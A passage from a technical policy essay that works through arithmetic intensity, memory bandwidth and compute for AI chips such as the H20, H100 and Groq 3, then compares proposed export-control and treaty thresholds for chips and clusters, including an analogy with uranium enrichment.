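In the simplest design, every head has its own keys and values. Llama 3.1 70B uses grouped-query attention, in which eight heads share each key and value. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one compressed list of 512 numbers per token in each layer, shared by all 128 heads, plus 64 numbers for the token's position. At 16 bits per number, this takes 1,152 bytes, compared with about 65,500 for storing a separate key and value of 128 numbers each for every head.

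A head could expand the compressed list back into its own key and value, but it would have to do so for every earlier token. Since the expansion is a matrix multiplication, the software can get the same result by applying one matrix to the head's query and another to its output. All 128 heads then work directly on the compressed list, which serves as both key and value. For each stored token:

operations = 128 heads × 2 × (576 + 512) = 278,528

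bytes read = 576 numbers × 2 = 1,152

arithmetic intensity = 278,528 ÷ 1,152 ≈ 242 operations per byte

The 576 comes from comparing the query with everything stored, and the 512 comes from mixing the values. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 70B gives the earlier figure of 8. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) estimates, as a rule of thumb, that the intensity is about the number of heads that share a key in grouped-query attention, and about twice the total number of heads in MLA.

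At 8 operations per byte, memory limits attention on both the H20 and the H100. An intensity of 242 is far above the H20's machine balance of 37 and slightly below the H100's 295. This design change therefore makes attention compute-limited on the H20 and lets the H100 use most of its arithmetic units and most of its bandwidth at once.

DeepSeek's *A Deep-Dive Into the New Flash MLA Kernel* (2025) classifies the step as compute-limited even on an H800. The chip slows down under this load, which cuts its practical peak from 990 to about 865 TFLOPS and its balance to 258. DeepSeek rounds the intensity to twice the number of heads, or 256, so the H800 is almost at the boundary.

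*Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that the smaller cache raises the arithmetic in attention about fourfold, because each head now works on lists of 512 numbers instead of 128.

### Which chip wins?

Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, designed a variant of MLA that can run in two ways with the same weights. The software can leave the cache compressed, or expand it into eight sets of keys and values, each shared by 16 heads. The expanded form has an intensity of 16. They timed attention on single chips with 128 conversations of 8,192 tokens each:

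| Chip | New tokens per conversation in each step | Compressed cache (thousand tokens per second) | Expanded cache (thousand tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 1 | 261 | 75 |
| H800 | 2 | 272 | 148 |
| H20, 141 GB | 1 | 47 | 101 |
| H20, 141 GB | 2 | 54 | 145 |

For one new token with the compressed cache, the roofline model predicts that the H800 will be about 5.5 times as fast as the H20, and Meng and Pan measured the same ratio. With the expanded cache, it predicts that the H20 will be 43% faster, and they measured 35%. These figures cover attention in one layer, so they don't give the speed of a whole model.

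H20 owners can also recover some of the loss through their choice of format. When Meng and Pan converted DeepSeek-V3.1 to their design and ran it on eight H20s, the expanded form produced 22–35% more output than the compressed one at the same batch size. The conversion barely changed the model's average score on eight tests, but it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Dividing the heads among eight chips leaves each with 16, but each chip still has to read the whole compressed cache, so the intensity falls to about 30. That is just below the 141 GB H20's balance of 31, so memory should again limit the chip and the H20 should be faster than the H800. But in Meng and Pan's simulation of this case, the H800 was still 3.3 times as fast as the H20. This is probably because the matrix instructions on these chips process at least 64 rows at a time, so 16 heads take as long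 as 64. The H20's results are consistent with this, since its speed only doubled when it had an eighth as many heads to process.

A developer can also choose a model design to suit its chips. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), by the Chinese company StepFun, compares the theoretical cost of decoding on four kinds of chip. The H800 was the cheapest for DeepSeek-V3, while the H20 was the cheapest for Qwen3 235B, which uses grouped-query attention. StepFun argues that DeepSeek's method of reducing the cache requires too much arithmetic for weaker chips.

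In StepFun's Step-3, 64 attention heads share one key and one value. StepFun calculates that at 8 bits, Step-3's attention does about 128 operations per byte, compared with about 510 for DeepSeek-V3. In StepFun's test with 4,000-token conversations, Step-3 produced up to 4,039 tokens a second per Nvidia chip and DeepSeek-V3 produced 2,324. But 128 is still above the H20's 8-bit balance of 74, so Step-3's attention is also compute-limited on that chip.

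MLA also reverses the effect of long conversations. In the earlier example with Llama 3.1 70B, the H20 stayed ahead of the H100 at every batch size once conversations reached 32,000 tokens. By StepFun's counts, attention in DeepSeek-V3 accounts for about two-thirds of the arithmetic per token at 8,000 tokens and almost 90% at 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, with 8-bit numbers throughout, an H20 could produce at most about 450 tokens a second in total, and an H100 about 2,600.

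A longer conversation increases the bytes read and the operations in the same proportion, so the intensity of MLA attention stays at 242 operations per byte. The A100's balance is 153, so MLA attention is compute-limited on that chip at any length. This contradicts Somala's argument that older chips would stay competitive because very long conversations remain memory-limited even with MLA. His claim about memory limits could still hold on an H100 at its full rated speed, where the balance is above 242.

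### Quantisation

Quantisation means storing numbers in fewer bits. It always reduces the bytes a chip has to move, but it speeds up the arithmetic only if the chip has units for the smaller format.

*Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) gives the intensity for the weights as 2B ÷ bytes per weight, where B is the batch size. At 4 bits, or half a byte, that is 4B. In the 70-billion-weight example, changing from 8-bit to 4-bit weights doubles the single-user limit, from 57 to 114 tokens a second on the H20 and from 48 to 96 on the H100. Neither chip has 4-bit arithmetic units, so both would still calculate at 8 bits, and the H20's ceiling would stay at 2,114 tokens a second. The H20 would reach that ceiling at a smaller batch, and the H100 would overtake it from 23 conversations instead of 45.

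The KV cache can shrink in the same way. DeepSeek adopted an 8-bit cache for its V3.2 model because the 16-bit cache for a single 128,000-token request took 8.72 GiB, according to DeepSeek's *A Deep Dive Into The Flash MLA FP8 Decoding Kernel on Hopper* (2025). Requests of that size caused out-of-memory errors or forced the company to use small batches.

The chip has to convert the 8-bit numbers back before using them, so the number of bytes halves while the amount of arithmetic stays the same. MLA's intensity rises to about 480, above the balance of both the H100 and the H20. Extra memory bandwidth would then do little to speed up attention on either chip.

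Memory can still limit attention on newer chips. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) proposes a 4-bit cache with 4-bit arithmetic, which would give attention an intensity of about 970 operations per byte. The B300 has 4-bit units, and its balance for 4-bit arithmetic is higher, at about 1,690 operations per byte. Memory would therefore limit attention on the B300, although it limits neither the H20 nor the H100 in the 8-bit case.

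### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, in which a large model checks a small helper model's guesses, uses idle arithmetic units to save on memory reads. If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, the average number of tokens it gains from a pass with k guesses is:

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

With three guesses and an 80% chance of accepting each, the model produces an average of 2.95 tokens per pass. It reads its weights once instead of about three times, but does the arithmetic for four tokens, 36% more than it needs for the tokens it keeps. Checking four tokens at once also fills the arithmetic units at a quarter of the usual batch size, which for the H20 is about nine conversations instead of 37.

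MLA leaves little idle arithmetic capacity for this technique to use. In Meng and Pan's test, checking two tokens per step instead of one raised the H800's speed by 98% with the expanded cache but only 4% with the compressed one. On the H20, the gains were 44% and 14%, respectively. These figures count all tokens checked, and a real service would gain less because the model rejects some of them.

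Speculative decoding still speeds up models with MLA when the batch is small, because reading the weights then takes much of the time. Zadouri and colleagues also propose a design that splits the compressed cache into parts, each shared by some of the heads, so several chips don't all have to read the same data. The design's attention code ran up to twice as fast as DeepSeek's when the model checked two or more tokens at once.

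Real programs can fall well short of both hardware limits. Hazy Research (2025), a group at Stanford, timed DeepSeek's program on an H100 with four conversations of very different lengths, four new tokens in each, and 16 heads. It reached 144 TFLOPS and 1,199 GB/s, about 15% of the chip's peak compute and 36% of its memory bandwidth. Much of the loss came from starting separate programs on the chip and waiting for the longest conversation.

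### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits their speed, because each token uses only a few experts. With 16-bit weights and eight of 256 experts per token, the expert layers reach that point at about 1,180 conversations per batch on an H20 and about 9,440 on an H100.

Operators can reach such batches by combining the traffic of many chips. StepFun reports that DeepSeek uses 320 chips for one copy of V3's decoding system, so a batch of 9,440 conversations comes to about 30 per chip. StepFun objects that this requires a very large system and a fast network. It made the experts in Step-3 less sparse so that 32 chips are enough.

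Another approach puts attention and the experts on different chips. The experts' chips collect tokens from several attention chips, so they process larger batches. In *MegaScale-Infer* (2025), this separation raised decode output per chip to 2.56 times that of the widely used program vLLM and 1.28 times that of Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. The tests used 80 GB chips of the A100's generation, all of the same kind.

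*MegaScale-Infer* also describes a mixed cluster in which H20s handle attention and L40S cards handle the experts. The L40S's GDDR memory runs at 864 GB/s, well below the 1,400 GB/s limit in the Senate bills. So even decode, the stage most associated with fast memory, can partly run on cards that a bandwidth limit would not restrict. This split makes most sense for models with grouped-query attention. With MLA, attention also needs compute, and the H20 loses much of its advantage.

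### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Many operators now run prefill and decode on separate chips. When one chip does both, a long prompt can delay the next token for the chip's other users. Prefill also needs much less memory bandwidth than decode, so expensive HBM would be partly wasted on it. In a separated system, the prefill chip processes the prompt and sends the resulting KV cache over the network to a decode chip.

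MLA shortens this transfer. For a 128,000-token prompt, Llama 3.1 70B produces a 16-bit cache of about 43 GB, which takes at least 0.86 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit link. By DeepSeek's formula, the cache for its model is about 9.4 GB, so the minimum is 0.19 seconds.

At first, operators mostly used the same kind of chip for both prefill and decode. In September 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a chip specifically for prefill that uses 128 GB of GDDR7 instead of HBM. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, describe its design as strongly favouring compute over memory bandwidth, and argue that separating the two stages reaches its full potential only with specialised hardware for each.

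The chip's future soon became uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) noted that the chip was missing from Nvidia's main presentation in March 2026. ServeTheHome reported that Nvidia, when asked, said it was concentrating on its new Groq chips for decode. But Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) reports that Nvidia denied cancelling the chip.

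In September 2026, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said that Nvidia had restarted the Rubin CPX project and would begin production in the first quarter of 2027. Nvidia hasn't announced this. According to 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, the new version has 168 GB of HBM4 and nearly the compute of a standard Rubin chip, which has 288 GB. Hardwareluxx reports 288 GB for the new chip too, but 168 GB matches Kuo's total of 1.34 TB for eight chips.

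The redesign would change the chip's status under a bandwidth rule but not its purpose. A single HBM4 stack delivers about 2 TB/s, so any version with HBM4 would exceed a limit of 1,400 GB/s. Nvidia would instead save money on the links between chips, giving the chip 1 to 1.5 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, compared with 3.6 TB/s for a standard Rubin.

Huawei's Ascend 950PR, with 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, is mainly for prefill, while its Ascend 950DT, with 4 TB/s, is for both decode and training (hence "DT"). Bandwidth in this pair therefore separates prefill from decode and training, rather than training from inference. A limit of 2 TB/s, for example, would restrict Huawei's chip for decode as well as training.

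Huawei recommends the faster memory for training. Training's large matrix multiplications need little bandwidth, but memory limits some other steps, such as updating the optimiser's running averages, and reinforcement learning needs decode for its rollouts.

The 950PR could train models too. If it does half as many operations at 16 bits as at 8, its balance is about 310 operations per byte, close to the H100's 295. China's shortage of HBM is a major reason for the division of labour between the 950PR and the 950DT. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, but only about 320,000 of the 950DT, which needs HBM.

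### Memory on the processor itself

Some chips avoid DRAM for their most demanding work and hold the model in static memory (SRAM) on the same die as the arithmetic units. This SRAM is very fast because data travels a short distance over many wires. But each bit usually needs six transistors, compared with one transistor and a capacitor in DRAM, so very little SRAM fits on a chip.

Nvidia's Groq 3, the first chip from its $20 billion deal with the startup Groq, has only 512 MB of SRAM. 3DTested gives the SRAM's bandwidth as 150 TB/s, compared with 22 TB/s for the HBM4 on a Rubin chip. A rack with 256 Groq 3 chips holds about 128 GB of SRAM.

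The 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits would fill 137 Groq 3 chips. If each chip holds some of the layers and the chips work one after another, reading all the weights takes about 0.47 milliseconds. A single user could then get up to 2,100 tokens a second, compared with 57 on one H20. Passing results between the chips would lower that figure, and splitting each layer across several chips could raise it.

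Nvidia reported in August 2026 that the rack-scale system was in full production. It cited an Artificial Analysis benchmark in which the system produced 3,400 tokens a second running Gemma 4 31B, a model with less than half as many weights, on 100,000-token contexts. Nvidia pairs the Groq chips with Rubin chips, which handle prefill.

The American company Cerebras builds a single processor from a whole silicon wafer. According to the company, its WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s, so two wafers could hold the 70-billion-weight model. Cerebras sells the WSE-3 for both training and inference.

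A limit on DRAM bandwidth doesn't cover on-chip SRAM, the main source of speed in both the Groq 3 and the WSE-3. The US definition counts only traffic between a chip and its DRAM, so it excludes the Groq 3's 150 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth. A rule could still restrict such chips based on their compute or their links to other chips, and the WSE-3's compute is far above every US threshold. But a designer who had to stay under a DRAM bandwidth limit could give more of the die to SRAM, which would leave room for fewer arithmetic units and require many more chips.

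### Fast DRAM without HBM

The Shanghai start-up Dongfang Suanxin says it can get very high bandwidth from ordinary DRAM. It announced its DF1000 chip in July 2026. TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) gives the company's figures: 520 TFLOPS at 16 bits, 6.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 900 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips. That would be a third more memory bandwidth than an H200, with about half the compute.

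The company stacks the memory and logic vertically instead of placing them side by side on an interposer, so the connections can cover the whole face of the die rather than only its edges. This leaves room for many short wires, each of which can run more slowly than the wires to a GDDR chip. The logic uses a 14-nanometre process, several generations behind the one Nvidia used for the H100.

All of the DF1000's performance figures are the company's claims. The company's founder, Wei Shaojun, had earlier promoted a similar combination of 14-nanometre logic and 18-nanometre DRAM. Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* reported a claimed 120 TFLOPS for that design, less than a quarter of the DF1000's figure. The company said the DF1000 was ready for mass production and expected to ship it by the end of 2026. Wei concedes that stacking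 several layers often lowers manufacturing yields, and that China's limited access to advanced processes still caps performance.

If the claims are accurate, the DF1000 has a TPP of 8,320 and a balance of about 81 operations per byte, which is between the balances of the H20 and the A100. The US definition of total DRAM bandwidth would count its stacked memory, so a worldwide rule could cover it. US export controls on HBM would do little to restrict it, because the chip doesn't use HBM and, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, its entire supply chain is in China.

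## Which technical line would sort chips best?

The single-chip rule that best sorts today's products restricts any chip with either high compute or fast memory, and exempts products that aren't for data centres. But no limit on single chips can stop a buyer from connecting more of the permitted ones. A limit on whole clusters can prevent this if inspectors can find the clusters.

Researchers haven't agreed on what to measure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists an open question about which specifications best show whether a chip suits training or inference. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) see no clear line even between AI chips and other advanced chips.

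### Five tests

A useful line separates the chips now on sale that a government should restrict from those it should not. Which chips it should restrict depends on its aim. The comparison below assumes that the government wants to control large-scale AI, both training and inference, since the same chips that serve users can generate rollouts for training. Under that assumption, the line should restrict chips built for AI data centres and exempt gaming cards.

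The line also has to remain effective when manufacturers design chips to fall just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20 and the RTX Pro 5500. A good line would make such chips much worse at the work the government wants to limit.

Buyers shouldn't be able to get around the line by using more chips. A laboratory or customs officer should be able to apply it without trusting the seller. It should hardly affect people who play games, edit video or run a small university laboratory.

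A lower limit makes it harder to redesign chips to stay under it, but it also catches more gaming cards. Exempting gaming cards solves that problem, but then a chip's classification depends partly on how the manufacturer describes the product.

### Ten chips against five lines

The compute line in the table restricts chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The bandwidth line restricts chips with at least 1,400 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth, the figure in the recent Senate bills. The HBM line restricts any chip packaged with HBM. The combined line restricts any chip that reaches either the compute or the bandwidth limit.

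No law sets a limit on machine balance, so the table uses 200 operations per byte for dense 16-bit arithmetic, which is about the highest round number that would still restrict the H200. The Ascend figures assume that these chips do half as many operations at 16 bits as at 8. None of the five lines exempts products outside data centres.

| Chip | Compute | Bandwidth | Balance | HBM | Compute or bandwidth |
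|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Free | Restricted | Free | Restricted | Restricted |
| H100 | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| H200 | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Ascend 950DT | Restricted | Restricted | Free | Restricted | Restricted |
| Ascend 950PR | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Free | Restricted |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Restricted | Free | No result | Free | Restricted |
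| RTX 4090 | Restricted | Free | Free | Free | Restricted |
| RTX 5090 | Restricted | Restricted | Free | Free | Restricted |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Free | Restricted |
| RTX Pro 5500 | Free | Free | Unclear | Free | Free |

The correct classification of the two RTX Pro cards is debatable, because designers use them in workstations while Chinese companies order the Pro 5500 by the million for AI. Of the other eight chips, six belong in data centres and two in gaming computers. The compute line and the balance line each sort five of the eight correctly, and the other three lines each sort six.

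An exemption for products outside data centres would cover both gaming cards. The combined line would then sort all eight chips correctly, compared with seven each for compute alone and bandwidth alone, six for HBM and five for balance.

### The wrong verdicts

The compute line restricts both gaming cards but not the H20, although a buyer with enough H20s could train a large model. Lowering the limit to 2,300 would cover the H20, but it would also restrict more gaming cards, and Nvidia could reduce the chip's compute again.

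The bandwidth line misses the WSE-3, which keeps its working data in SRAM and so has no DRAM bandwidth to count. It also separates the RTX 5090 from the RTX 4090, though both are gaming cards.

Machine balance sorts chips worst, and it fails even for a government that wants to restrict only training. The Ascend 950DT, which Huawei sells for decode and training, would be unrestricted at about 125 operations per byte, while the 950PR, which Huawei designed mainly for prefill, would be restricted at about 310. Some classifications could also change easily. The H200 is only 3% above the limit, and the RTX 4090 would exceed it if the regulator used Nvidia's higher compute figure.

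The ratio is undefined for the WSE-3, because the chip's memory bandwidth is zero if SRAM isn't counted. Counting the SRAM wouldn't help, because at 21,000 TB/s the processor would need 4.2 million TFLOPS to reach 200 operations per byte, as much as about 4,250 H100s.

A line based on HBM would leave the Ascend 950PR unrestricted, if Epoch AI is right that the chip uses something closer to LPDDR. It would also leave out Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000, which the company says has more memory bandwidth than an H200. But it would restrict some products that few people would call AI chips, such as AMD's Radeon VII, a 2019 gaming card with HBM.

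The combined line's only clear mistakes are the two gaming cards, and the data-centre exemption corrects them. But with the exemption, the rule would restrict the server edition of Nvidia's PRO 6000 and not the workstation edition, even though their hardware is similar. The Pro 5500 doesn't need the exemption, because Nvidia kept it under both limits.

### The best case for a bandwidth limit

Adding a memory bandwidth limit to a compute limit closes the gap that Nvidia used for the H20. Bandwidth is also easy to check. Manufacturers print it on the datasheet, and a laboratory can confirm it by timing the chip as it copies a large block of data. Compute is harder to compare, because the figure depends on the number format and on what the manufacturer counts.

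A bandwidth limit should also go out of date more slowly than a compute limit. At the growth rates Ma and Patterson report for Nvidia's chips, compute doubles about every 19 months and memory bandwidth about every 29.

Owners can't easily add HBM to a finished chip, because the stacks are inside the package and there is no socket for another one. GDDR is easier to change. Chinese resellers, for example, sell RTX 4090s upgraded to 48 GB.

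HBM also comes from only three manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). A government or treaty body could station inspectors at their factories and compare the number of stacks they ship with the number of chips that packaging companies report. A Blackwell package contains eight stacks, so a company that declared a million packages should have received eight million stacks, plus some for failed assemblies. A large unexplained surplus of stacks would be a reason to look for undeclared chips.

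HBM production is less concentrated than some other parts of the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to produce them. But TSMC also makes phone and computer processors, while most HBM goes into data-centre chips, so HBM shipments are a closer guide to how many AI chips exist. The MIRI draft would monitor the production of both HBM and logic dies, then testing, packaging and assembly, and would halt AI chip production at any factory where monitoring wasn't possible.

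This concentration may not last. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware controls are practical while there are only a few manufacturers, and that this period is getting shorter. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, expect the supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years. Dongfang Suanxin's claims, if accurate, support Ansari, because a count of HBM would miss a chip that uses stacked ordinary DRAM.

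Few companies make HBM, which is a good reason to count stacks at the factory. It is a weaker reason to restrict individual chips at a threshold of 1,400 GB/s, because inspectors would need to know how many stacks each company received regardless of the finished chip's speed.

### The best case against it

A limit on each chip's memory bandwidth raises the cost of inference but doesn't cap the amount, because buyers can combine chips. Four RTX 4090s match the bandwidth of one H20, though each is well below the 1,400 GB/s limit. If Chinese cloud companies receive 700,000 RTX Pro 5500s, those cards will have as much total bandwidth as about 245,000 H20s, and none will exceed the limit.

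Bandwidth is also a poor guide to how well a chip trains. A large matrix multiplication performs 2,730 operations per byte of memory traffic, so a chip with 1,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth could in theory keep about 3,550 TFLOPS busy. That is 3.6 times the compute of an H100, yet a rule based only on bandwidth would leave the chip unrestricted. Other training steps need more bandwidth, so a real chip would fall short of this figure, but a rule without a compute limit would still miss powerful training hardware.

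Scher and colleagues similarly acknowledge that high-bandwidth memory matters in training but consider it less important than operations per second, so they measure clusters mainly by compute.

How much bandwidth matters for inference depends on model design. The H20 loses its advantage in attention when a model uses DeepSeek's compressed cache. A bandwidth limit meant to restrict inference would work less well if developers shifted more of the work to arithmetic.

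The limit doesn't account for memory capacity either, although capacity makes the Pro 5500 much faster than the RTX 5090 with large models.

### How does this compare with uranium?

Several proposals for international AI rules are modeled on the nuclear system, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites. That system has a well-known technical line, which classes uranium as highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, and most power reactors use fuel with 3% to 5%.

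One reason for the line is critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. Some split other nuclei, some are absorbed without splitting anything, and some escape through the surface. A larger piece loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, and each neutron is more likely to split another nucleus if the uranium is more enriched.

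A bare sphere of nearly pure uranium-235 becomes critical at about 50 kg. At 20% enrichment, it takes several hundred kilograms, too much for a practical weapon. Below roughly 5%, no amount of uranium metal will sustain the fast chain reaction that a bomb needs. (Reactors can use such fuel because they slow the neutrons down.)

Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Physicists measure this work in separative work units. Producing 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units, if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. Producing 4.5 kg of 20% enriched uranium, which contains the same amount of uranium-235, takes about 172 units, or 89% of the total. Even enriching to 5%, for reactor fuel, takes about two-thirds of the work.

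The early stages of enrichment take the most work because they remove the most material. Natural uranium has about 138 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 20% has only four.

The 20% line for uranium enrichment resembles the 1,400 GB/s line for chips in some respects. Nothing changes abruptly at either line, and both are useful because officials can measure enrichment and bandwidth. Designers also work just below both lines, so a permitted product can be close to what the rule restricts. Some research reactors use uranium enriched to 19.75%, and the Pro 5500 has a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s.

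The comparison between memory bandwidth and uranium enrichment fails because bandwidth adds up when a buyer collects more chips. Two chips with 1 TB/s each have 2 TB/s together, whereas combining two batches of uranium enriched to 5% gives a larger batch that is still enriched to 5%. Machine balance is a proportion like enrichment, so it stays the same when a buyer adds chips, but it sorts chips worst of all the measures.

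Unlike uranium, chips also need no conversion. A country with a stock of 19.75% uranium would have to enrich it further to make a practical weapon, and inspectors might notice the centrifuges. The owner of a thousand permitted graphics cards needs only servers, cables and software, which ordinary data centres already have.

Besides the 20% line, the IAEA uses "significant quantities" to plan inspections. These are 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, so inspectors track material on both sides of the line. The equivalent for chips would be a limit on each owner's total holdings, including permitted chips.

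Critical mass also stays constant, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model of the same ability takes a third as many operations each year as the year before.

### Could a chip be built to be bad at training?

A government could avoid choosing a number if manufacturers made chips that ran models well but couldn't train them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the feasibility of such inference-only chips as medium and estimate that developing them would take one to four years. They warn that making the chips bad enough at training may be "extremely difficult or effectively impossible".

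Training and inference use much of the same arithmetic. For each layer, the backward pass adds two matrix multiplications to the one that inference needs, one to pass the error back to the previous layer and one to find how each weight should change. Units that multiply matrices quickly for prefill therefore also do so for training.

Some inference chips lack other features that training needs. Scher and Thiergart describe designs that carry out operations in a fixed order and don't include the operations for the backward pass. They think such chips could already be useful under domestic law, since companies mostly obey the law and employees might report violations. They are much less confident about an agreement between rival states, because a state could spend heavily to get around the design. They also mention a developer's account of training a model on Inferentia, a chip that Amazon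 made for inference.

A designer could go further and build one model's weights permanently into the silicon. The owner couldn't use that chip to adjust those weights, but would need new chips for every new model. Developers release models every few months, so few buyers would choose this unless the law required it.

Even a perfect inference-only chip would contribute to training. It could generate synthetic data, or rollouts if its weights could be replaced. A developer could move all generation to inference-only chips and keep far fewer ordinary chips for the weight updates.

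Inference-only chips would also take years to make up a large share of the world's compute. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing and testing them would take at least two years, and manufacturing enough of them would take more time. The millions of general-purpose chips already in use would still need a different rule.

### Restricting the connections instead

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about limiting communication between groups of chips. Inspectors would let a group of up to 128 chips, for example, exchange data at full speed, but allow very little traffic into or out of the group. The method works with existing chips and relies on special networking equipment, cameras and physical inspections. Inspectors never have to see the owner's code.

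It works because generated text takes up far less data than the gradients exchanged in training a large model. If 128 H20s each produced 714 tokens a second, the speed in Ant Group's busiest test, and each token took up four bytes, the chips would together send about 3 megabits a second. In distributed training of a 70-billion-weight model, they might have to exchange 140 GB of 16-bit gradients. Each exchange would take 31 hours over a connection of 10 megabits a second.

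The limit would also slow reinforcement learning if the group generated rollouts for a training cluster elsewhere. Receiving 70 GB of new 8-bit weights would take almost 16 hours, whereas in INTELLECT-2, delivering the weights took about 14 minutes. Synthetic data is ordinary text, so it would still pass through easily.

This limit applies to interconnect bandwidth, so it would restrict an H20 and an H100 equally despite their different memory. Scher and Thiergart note that images and video need far more bandwidth than text, so the limit might prevent some permitted services. They also note that changes in how developers train models, such as exchanging gradients less often, could make the limit less effective.

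### Limits on whole clusters

The MIRI draft sets its threshold by total compute rather than by chip type. Any cluster of AI chips with more compute than 16 H100s, or 253,184 in total processing performance (TPP), would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work on a job together, or have more than 25 gigabits a second of total bandwidth between their servers.

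Unlike every single-chip line, this limit still works when small chips replace large ones, because the total compute doesn't change. It also applies to faster chips without a new definition. A server with eight B300s counts as about 27 H100s, which exceeds the limit. By compute alone, the limit would allow 106 H20s, which together have about eight times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s. But the draft also caps a cluster's total accelerator memory at 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s.

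Ordinary users would be far below the limit. An RTX 5090 counts for less than 3% of it, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit would affect universities and small companies with three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. They could keep using their chips, but might have to move them to a monitored data centre and connect remotely.

Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 H100s to fit their limits on training. They would require approval for runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. With 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a modest model but would be too slow to train a prohibited one.

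Other proposals set the line much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that would require licences for clusters above 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at 16 bits. Both would ban clusters a hundred times as large.

A limit on cluster size is harder to check than a datasheet, because someone has to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to locate and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100s, which draw some 10 megawatts, but they caution that this relies on a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit of 16 is far below what satellites can reveal, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, mandatory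 declarations, inspections and whistleblowers.

Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would still have to tell training from inference. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use, network traffic and memory bandwidth, but in cooperative data centres where nobody was trying to disguise the work. Reinforcement learning would be a hard case because the MIRI draft counts it as training, but the chips that generate rollouts run ordinary inference software.

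The chips themselves could provide more reliable monitoring. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and memory accesses, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a chip's owner could tamper with them. Secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough.

Progress in algorithms would lower the safe limit. If developers need a third as many operations each year as the year before, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 0.6 after three years to give the same protection, which is the compute of one and a half RTX 5090s. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason their draft also restricts research into better training methods.
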